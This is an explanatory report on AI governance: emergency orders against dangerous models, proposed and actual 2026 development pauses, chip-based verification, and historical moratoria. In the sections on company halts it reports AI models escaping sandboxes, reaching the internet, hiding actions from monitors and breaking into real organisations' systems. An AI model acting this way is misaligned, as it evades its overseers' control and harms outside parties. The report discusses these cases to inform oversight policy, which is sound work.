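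CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a dangerous model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that lets the Commerce Secretary issue the order directly.

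Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any resulting commitments legally binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to judge them by.

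| Design | Who decides | Standard | Time limits | If officials do nothing | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | The developer may launch | Presumably the courts, as with other agency decisions |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Provisional order up to 45 days; final order 90 days, renewable | The model stays available, and any order lapses | A Commerce hearing, then a federal court in Washington |
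| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Company reports within 15 days | The system keeps running | Presumably the courts, as with other agency decisions |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Evaluators report such a risk within 72 hours | The model stays available | Presumably a higher court |
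| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Action must be "necessary and appropriate" | None fixed | The model stays on the market | EU courts |

### How an emergency order would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a retrained version of Heron crosses that threshold, and the Secretary serves its developer with a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request, by 10 April at the latest, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The order lapses by 15 April.

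To keep Heron suspended, the Secretary must by then have issued a final order with a written finding. That order lasts 90 days, until mid-July, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. The Secretary can't extend the suspension with a second provisional order on the same facts. Every order must also state what would end it, which Anthropic never learned from the June directive.

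The bill is weakest in the first 45 days, when courts may hear constitutional claims but can't otherwise review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. A Secretary could therefore repeat the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models without any judge looking at the evidence. Only final orders must be published, but Congress would at least receive a copy of the provisional order, with the preliminary reasons, within three days.

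The standard is also looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of contributing to the same scale of harm as in Anthropic's draft. The risk must therefore be present or impending, but the harm can be some way off. A Secretary could argue that a model able to help with a weapon is a present risk even if nobody is known to be planning an attack, though a court might read the definition more narrowly.

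An order covering Heron also covers fine-tuned copies and later models trained largely on its answers. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would seem not to bind someone who had independently downloaded Heron's weights.

The bill also requires the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed verification organisation for ongoing checks. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary within 72 hours. Verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to the expected-value rule, whereas the emergency power requires no such comparison.

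In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. He is right about the text. If the verifier is slow or the danger is unclear, Heron launches, and the Secretary has to act after the launch.

### What silence means

The American AI Security Act requires a review before launch, but the value of that requirement depends on the NSA's staffing. CAISI completed just over 40 evaluations in the 21 months after its first testing agreements, or roughly two a month. If the NSA worked at that pace and developers submitted 40 models and major updates a year, it would review 24 of them, and the other 16 would launch without a review.

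Under default refusal, a model cannot be released if the agency doesn't decide in time. The same 16 models would stay off the market, and by the end of the year a new applicant would wait about eight months for review. When the agency is understaffed, default release exposes the public to unreviewed models, while default refusal delays developers and their customers. Default refusal also gives developers a reason to lobby for more reviewers, which they lack if they can launch when the reviewers run out of time.

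Under a 1938 American law, a new drug could go on sale by default 60 days after the manufacturer applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or postponed the date. In 1960 the agency gave Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, the application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She found the safety data inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. During the delay, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a new drug has needed the agency's explicit approval.

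Kelsey's persistence kept the drug off the American market, but a system that relies on one stubborn official is fragile. Her method also shows that even when release is the default, a determined agency can in effect refuse it by asking for more information. An AI law would have to specify who decides whether a submission is complete.

Deadlines can distort a review even when a missed deadline counts as a refusal. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, found with two colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than others. Reviewers who are short of time may approve drugs they would otherwise have questioned. The NSA would face the same pressure on day 59, so reviewers need adequate funding whether a missed deadline means approval or refusal. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants Congress to authorise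 at least $100 million a year.

Drug law now treats an agency's silence as permission at one stage and refusal at another. A company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after notifying the FDA unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug without the agency's approval. An AI law could copy this. If the NSA didn't respond within 60 days, Heron's developer could open the model to a limited group, but public access or the release of weights would need explicit approval. A backlog at the agency would then delay the riskier step without blocking limited access, which is easier to reverse.

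### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Supporters of an approval requirement often point to how medicines are regulated. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a government licence depends at least partly on experiments the applicant must carry out. The great strength of approval regulation is that it produces evidence. Drug companies pay for expensive trials because they can't sell their drugs without them.

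In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients with a certain condition to a drug or a comparison treatment and measure the difference in outcomes. A large, well-run trial shows the drug's average effect at a given dose in people like those patients. The regulator then approves the drug for that condition, without certifying that it is safe in every combination or for every purpose.

Heron has no equivalent to a drug's dose or the condition it treats. Testing it also differs from a drug trial because criminals will look for whatever the testers missed. Carpenter and Ezell list several other reasons why drug-style approval fits AI poorly. The product is hard to define, because developers revise models and customers attach them to other software. Some harms are so unfamiliar that nobody can sensibly estimate their probability. Harm can spread well beyond the user, and responsibility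 is divided among those who train, adapt and host a model. Carpenter and Ezell still think experience with lighter rules and better tests could make approval more workable later.

Time is another difference. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 weeks apart. At the FDA's pace, a regulator would often be reviewing a model that its developer had already replaced.

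The comparison is more useful for thinking about errors. Officials who get more blame for a bad drug than for a late one have a reason to be too slow. Sexton gives the example of a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. A regulator that could refuse Heron would have the same reason to delay.

Wrongful approval can be harder to correct for an AI model than for a drug. A regulator can recall a drug, and patients use up their supply, but nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them. This is a good argument for demanding more evidence before an open release than before a hosted one.

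### Authority and free speech

The export directive against Anthropic rested on a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has expected clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political importance. A statute that explicitly grants the power is therefore much safer for the government than an old one applied to something it wasn't written for.

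The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government by making the act's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could challenge any other order issued on that ground in court. But the limit depends on the reason given, so an administration that cited espionage or foreign policy might still use export controls. The administration's brief explanation in June would leave plenty of room for argument.

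The outcome of a free speech challenge is harder to predict. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get permission before they speak. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. Another appeals court held in 2001 that code is speech but that the government may regulate what the code does.

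Model weights are less clearly protected speech than Bernstein's program, because no person wrote them and nobody can read them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A developer who publishes weights alongside research probably has the best free-speech claim. The claim is weaker for a company if the government suspends its hosted service because the model can break into computers.

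If courts did treat a release as speech, the procedure would matter a lot. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to act within a short fixed time, go to court itself and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft comes close to that standard because Commerce has to persuade a judge. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be much harder to defend.

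### Favouring the companies already at the frontier

Sexton warns that verifiers could approve models without proper scrutiny, because the developers they check also pay them. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by licensing verifiers, setting conflict-of-interest rules and revoking a verifier's licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected. It also shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct, which removes one of the stronger reasons for an auditor to be careful. Gottheimer would rely on government reviewers instead, arguing that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances.

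Letting the government decide brings back the danger of political misuse. But as Sexton points out, the government effectively has a veto already, so the practical choice is whether to write rules for it.

A review can favour large companies even if nobody corrupts it. In a 2004 article, Carpenter showed that an honest drug regulator may approve familiar firms faster because it is less uncertain about them. The NSA already knows the leading AI companies, so it might likewise approve their models faster than a newcomer's. The FRONTIER Act spares smaller developers the cost of a verifier, but its emergency orders apply to them too, which makes sense because the power to issue those orders is based on danger.

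### State laws and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act would also override some state laws. An earlier draft would have barred state rules on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill's preemption has no time limit but covers only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state laws the bill targets.

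None of those laws requires a state's approval before a release. The bill would stop states from adding such a requirement, because it covers any certification or "other approval" connected with catastrophic risk that a developer must obtain. Its sponsors want to prevent a patchwork of rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). That aim is reasonable, because a model offered online reaches every state at once, and the strictest state could end up deciding for all of them. But if the federal office were slow or reluctant to act, no state could require its own approval instead.

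Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has moved towards a federal minimum that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Ted Lieu, who leads the Kill Switch bill, would also reject federal standards that stop states from setting stricter rules. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's. In June the company wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so whether it has changed its position depends on how strong one considers its draft.

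No bill had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees in July, and the other two bills were also in committee in November. All three lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which proposed a review office in the Commerce Department, lapsed the same way two years earlier. Lieu wants his bill passed before the January deadline. In the new Congress, Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down.

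### Powers in other countries

Few countries have used a legal power over the release of AI models. A November 2026 comparison of 24 countries by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, found relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment in only five. The researchers looked for approval, licensing or filing requirements, duties to reduce risks, and ways to suspend or withdraw a system.

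To be counted, a country also needed a record of an authority suspending, withdrawing or restricting an AI system since January 2024. The figure of five leaves out governments that have such powers but had not used them in that period. It may also include countries whose action had little to do with frontier dangers, because the researchers counted decisions by privacy and consumer regulators. Italy's data-protection authority, for example, acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. China's filing system fits the description well.

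### Models that stay inside the company

If restrictions apply only at release, Heron's developer can still use the model internally. The NSA would begin its review only before release, the Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to others, and Article 93 generally applies to models on the European market. The stricter the restrictions on release, the more a company gains by keeping its best model in-house. Only the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft cover internal use.

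Even the FRONTIER Act might not have stopped OpenAI's tests before the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike California's law, the Act makes loss of control of a model reportable even if nobody is injured, so OpenAI might have had to report the compromised package server. To stop the tests, the Secretary would then have had to find a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and a hijacked server was weak evidence of that.

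The bill lets the Secretary tailor an order, for instance by cutting off one route to the internet while other work continues. But it sets the same standard for that small step as for shutting down the whole model. A lower standard for brief, narrow orders would be more useful. Cutting off internet access for one set of tests would have delayed OpenAI by a few days, and might have been enough on 8 July.

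## Proposed and actual pauses in AI development

OpenAI cut its models off from the internet in 2026, after halting work on the most capable ones for 11 days. No law required the halt. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work several times that year, always on their own initiative and for weeks at most. Campaigners and researchers had been asking for much longer pauses since 2023.

In a pause, Heron's developer could stop training the model, stop its staff from using it, or only delay the public launch. In September 2026, Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If only the launch were delayed, Heron would keep improving, with its developer as the only user.

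Judging a pause also requires knowing what triggers it, whom it binds, who checks compliance and what ends it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. An exchange can do this because it sees every trade and runs the market, but nobody has that view of AI development or that control over it.

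### What the proposals would stop

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company four months later. No leading laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained with some justification that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. The institute suggested using training compute as a proxy for a system's power, but the letter gave no compute threshold.

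The institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely, and "strong public buy-in", rather than for a fixed period. The signatories did not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, and a company may not know beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence. In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a bill for such a ban in the British Parliament, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress.

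The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, proposed numerical limits for such a ban in a draft international agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Heron, at 9 × 10^24, would be at nine times the limit. The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, but allow today's safe applications to remain in use.

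*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers pause work when a model fails an agreed set of tests, for example because it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The model's developer stops the related work and tells the other developers, who stop similar work. They study the ability, add precautions, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. In the weakest version, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In stronger versions, they could sign a collective agreement, have a single auditor test all their models, or be required by law to pause.

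The auditor is important because a developer has a reason to test less thoroughly if a bad result would halt the whole industry. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that competition law is another obstacle, since competitors who agree to stop work can look like a cartel.

More recent proposals from inside the industry would slow progress rather than stop it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Institute for Progress. They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause. He said the companies wanted the option to pause later, with a third party's support.

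In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, and OpenAI then did the same. He said that pacing does not mean halting training.

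He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He points to the growing use of AI to build AI and to the Hugging Face breach, after which he feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

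Amodei's sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

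If a company finishes a frontier model every 90 days and uses each one to build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16%, and a 90-day wait would double it. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models would continue the work during the wait.

| Proposal | What stops | What starts it | Who is bound | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Publication | All laboratories | No inspector named | At least six months |
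| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Adoption of a ban | Everyone | No inspector named | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Entry into force | Countries that join | Chip tracking and inspections | A judgement that development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
| *Coordinated Pausing*, 2023 | Work related to a dangerous capability | A failed test | Participating developers, or all of them by law | Depends on the version | Agreed safety thresholds |
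| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 2026 | Nothing yet | A later decision | Countries that agree | A capacity still to be built | Left open |
| Amodei's speed limit, 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Completion of a frontier model | Anthropic now; frontier developers by law | Embedded evaluators | 14 days; 60 to 90 under the proposed law |

Altman and Brockman proposed common capability limits, which would be another kind of stop. Pachocki had suggested such a limit on 22 November 2026, to apply until laboratories can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). It might be lifted once laboratories have an alternative to reading a model's chain of thought. The limit would be based partly on the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's internal code.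 Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. He hasn't proposed that range as the limit, so the scheme still lacks a threshold.

### What the companies actually halted

OpenAI's first halt followed the Hugging Face breach. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some of its frontier training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it also shifted resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant for deployment and lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, so the halt evidently did not prevent a major launch that quarter.

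The September halt was broader. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and then, according to the Associated Press, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its released products stayed available, and some agents kept working on the company's behalf. OpenAI set teams of these agents to break out of its research environments, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet, and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them.

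OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, its testers had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors detecting it, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

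The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, and no outsider appears to have approved it. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

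Anthropic's summer halts were narrower. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its evaluation transcripts. It found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It does not appear to have published a test that had to be passed before either restarted.

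That autumn Anthropic also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect its weights and improve its alignment work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month. Amodei presented it as a safety measure a month later. The post accepts that something was probably delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

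| Halt in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Outside check before restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July and August | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training environments | None known |
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning for deployment; the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | None known |
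| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | None known |
| Anthropic, November to January | Concerns about weight security and alignment | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | None known |

The 14-day wait has an exception that will be difficult to police. Anthropic's staff may use the new model during that time for alignment, security and safety work, but not for research aimed at making later models more capable. A tool that finds errors in training code serves both purposes, and Anthropic decides how to classify it.

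An embedded evaluator could examine such decisions, but the arrangement is already weaker than promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that the laboratories are letting evaluators in without giving them everything an employee can see, because they want to protect trade secrets. That worry is understandable, but with limited access, evaluators may be unable to establish that forbidden work has stopped.

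### How inspectors could check an international pause

Governments would have even less reason to take each other's word, so verifying an international pause on training would probably rely on tracking chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of very advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Inspectors could start from the factories' production records and follow each chip to its buyer.

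MIRI's draft would require owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach the 10^24 limit. An owner of a few chips could therefore stay off the register without posing much of a threat.

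Inspectors would then need to check that registered chips stay where their owners say they are. They can visit and compare serial numbers, or have each chip answer a coded signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Large data centres are hard to hide in any case, because satellites can photograph their buildings and cooling equipment, and grid operators can see how much power they draw.

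Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Under a pause that spares existing services, data centres could keep running existing models for customers but could not train new ones. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and check from time to time that the weights still match it. They could also ask the operator to record all its work, then repeat a random sample on trusted machines. If an operator had disguised 1% of its work, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

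That figure assumes that the records cover every chip and that an honest rerun gives the same result. Small numerical differences between machines already make the second assumption harder to rely on. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because most of its computing consists of a model producing answers, which looks much like serving ordinary users. An operator could collect millions of those answers during the pause and use them for training elsewhere.

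Undeclared chips are the most serious gap. A government that had kept back 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about 29 days. The chips would draw a little over a megawatt, which an ordinary industrial building can supply, so satellites would be of little use. Inspectors would have to rely on gaps in sales records, intelligence and insiders willing to talk. A treaty could give them the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice, but governments would resist visits to military data centres because inspectors might learn far more there than whether training had stopped.

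Better methods would also weaken the limit, as they do any fixed compute threshold, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research too. The research restrictions are the hardest part to verify, because a few people with an idea and a small computer leave almost no trace.

Verification can be useful even if it is imperfect. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites under a 1987 treaty, although neither trusted the other. A check that catches every training run of 10^26 operations but misses some of 10^24 would still slow competition at the frontier. But AI is harder to verify than missiles, because the computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year and models can be copied over a network.

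### Rivals who do not stop

A company that pauses alone risks falling behind its rivals without making anyone safer. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September halt came "at a real competitive cost" and that it could not see what standards its rivals were applying. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

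Those costs were evidently bearable, but a year-long pause would be harder to bear. The Information estimated that the computing agreements Anthropic entered in the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion, a figure Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. During a pause, a company with commitments on that scale would be paying for chips it could not use for their main purpose. Anthropic has also been a listed company since November, so its investors can sell their shares at any time.

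Altman raised the possibility of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei says that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Explicitly exempting safety agreements from competition law would remove much of the legal difficulty, but it could also protect agreements to keep prices high or newcomers out.

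The harder version of the objection concerns China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he combines it with limits on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft and distillation. This limits any pause to the length of America's lead. thezvi thinks that lead is larger than Amodei allows, and that Chinese laboratories would push the frontier much less if American ones stopped. The argument has some merit, since distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, but nobody has tested it, and the consequences of being wrong would be serious.

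thezvi also asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The question is a good one because it separates two positions that the argument about rivals tends to blur. Someone who would accept a universal pause disagrees with MIRI about what is achievable. Someone who would reject it even then thinks that AI's benefits outweigh the danger, or that developers can manage the danger as they go.

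### The jump after a pause

A pause in training frontier models might increase the danger later. Chip factories would keep producing during the pause, and researchers would keep finding better methods. When training resumed, developers could use all the new chips and methods at once and skip the intermediate models that would have let people spot new dangers earlier. This problem is known as a compute overhang.

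Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew at least fourfold a year up to 2024. If the supply of chips grows at that rate during a pause and methods improve threefold a year, developers can effectively use roughly 12 times as much compute after a one-year pause as before it. The factor is about 3.5 after six months, 1.3 after six weeks and 1.08 after 11 days. The halts of 2026 were far too short to cause a noticeable jump, but the six-month pause requested in 2023 would probably have caused a moderate one.

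These figures overstate the problem if investors stop buying chips they can't use for training, and understate it if a long pause lets developers prepare designs that would normally take several generations of models to test. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is stronger, because no long pause has happened.

Supporters of a pause reply that development could restart gradually. If a treaty let developers double their effective compute every three months after a one-year halt, they would need almost 11 months to use up the twelvefold backlog and would have time to test a model at each step. Limiting chip production during the pause would reduce the backlog. Both remedies require someone to keep control after the pause has formally ended, when the pressure to lift all restrictions will be strongest. A single company that pauses while its rivals keep training can use neither remedy.

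### Lost benefits, concentrated power and a missing exit

Every pause postpones the benefits of AI, as Bostrom stresses. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still favours slowing down, because he believes the time gained would reduce the chance of losing everything. MIRI's draft limits the loss of benefits by letting people keep using the models they already have. A hospital could go on using Heron but would wait longer for something better.

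A pause can also preserve the lead of the companies that have the best models when it starts, because newcomers could not train anything to challenge them. If the pause covered only public release, those companies would also be the only ones using the newest models. Stopping internal use as well would remove part of their advantage. Governments would gain power too, since an agency that can inspect every data centre can harass the owners it dislikes. That risk is harder to avoid, and the best protection is probably an international body with inspectors from several countries.

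A pause also needs a way to end. OpenAI's September halt did fairly well here because the problem was concrete. The company could look for holes in its network, close the ones it found and start again, though it judged its own fixes. A pause to solve alignment has no clear end, because no accepted test shows that a very capable model will behave well when it matters. If nobody knows how to meet the condition for ending a pause, it becomes a ban, which people who would accept a pause may not accept. Supporters of the 2025 statement could reasonably reply that uncertainty about how models will behave is the reason to wait.

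AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes slowing AI development without halting it. Each company would have to spend a minimum share of its computing on safety work, and the government would adjust that minimum as it measured models' capabilities. For example, if the minimum rose from 20% for models like Heron to 60% for much stronger ones, the share left for making models more capable would fall from 80% to 40%. Progress would slow without anyone having to decide when to stop or restart.

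Auditors inside the companies would check the shares of computing. Each company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the computing it counted as safety research, so that auditors would not have to argue over what qualifies. A company would gain little by hiding capability work there, because its competitors could read the results. The rule also answers Amodei's question to supporters of the 2023 letter about what anyone would do with the extra time. It could still fail if a company published something useless and called it safety work.

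### Washington, Beijing and the public

President Trump rejected the call to slow down within days of Amodei's September essay. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." It also quotes the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip export controls made the essay easy to interpret that way. A Chinese official asked to accept inspectors would want to know why the country proposing them was also trying to deny China chips.

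After Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported at the time that the next exchange was due by November. The agreement set no limit on training and created no inspections. The incident channel could still be useful if, for example, a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese system and Beijing had to judge quickly whether it was under attack.

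IFP recommends that the US government use the dialogue for more than incidents, so that the two countries also write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and prepare verification measures. Neither government could currently check that the other had paused, and training inspectors and developing tamper-resistant chips takes years. Starting that work now therefore makes sense even for people who oppose a pause today.

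American voters are more cautious about AI than their president. In a podcast after the November elections, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, cited polling that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. About 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly. The podcast doesn't name the pollsters, but the first figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey, conducted before the Hugging Face breach.

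People who support AI safety rules may not support a pause, and poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In spring 2023, YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51% in favour of a pause and 25% opposed the same year. Neither survey included questions about how long people would wait for a particular medicine, or whether they would still want the pause if China refused to join.

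The president could also veto an AI bill that the public supports. The host, Rob Wiblin, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes it needs to overcome a Senate filibuster, but not enough to override a Trump veto. He expects that to change only after an incident at least as shocking as the summer's, and guesses that the public will then make a simple demand to ban superintelligence. Legislators who knew little about AI would have to write that ban into law within weeks, so he wants people to draft the legislation now.

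## Moratoria and registries in biology, nuclear testing and climate engineering

Scientists and governments halted dangerous work decades before AI companies tried to. Some of those halts lasted for years, and a few led to rules that are still in use. Others ended when somebody ignored them. The difference depended partly on how many people could do the work alone and on what those people needed from others, such as grants, a medical licence or publication in a good journal.

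### When few people had the means

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. They used plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry foreign genes into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some scientists who requested plasmids planned to put tumour-virus genes into bacteria. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had given up the same experiment two years earlier because colleagues feared that the bacteria, a species that lives in the human gut, might escape and spread cancer.

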